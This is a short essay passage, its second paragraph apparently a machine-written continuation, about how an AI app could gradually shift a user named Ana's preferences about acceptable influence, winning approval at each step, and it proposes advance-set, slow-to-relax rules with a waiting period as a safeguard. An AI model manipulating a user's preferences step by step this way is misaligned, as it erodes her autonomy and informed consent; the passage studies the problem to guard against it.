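Her preferences about influence can change too. The app might start with reminders she likes, then add small rewards, then messages about her family, getting her approval at each step. By the end, she might accept methods she would have rejected at the start. This is the endorsement problem again, now applied to her preferences about influence. Appealing to her preferences about how those preferences may change would only postpone the problem.

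A practical answer is to let Ana set the rules before the AI starts working on her evenings, and to make them easy to tighten but slow to relax. If she wants to allow a new kind of influence, the AI could stop using its existing methods for a month, then ask her again before using the new one. The delay would give her a chance to reconsider without the AI's encouragement, though it couldn't undo what the AI had already taught her. It would also sometimes postpone a change she really wanted, and she could decide at the start how long the wait should be.
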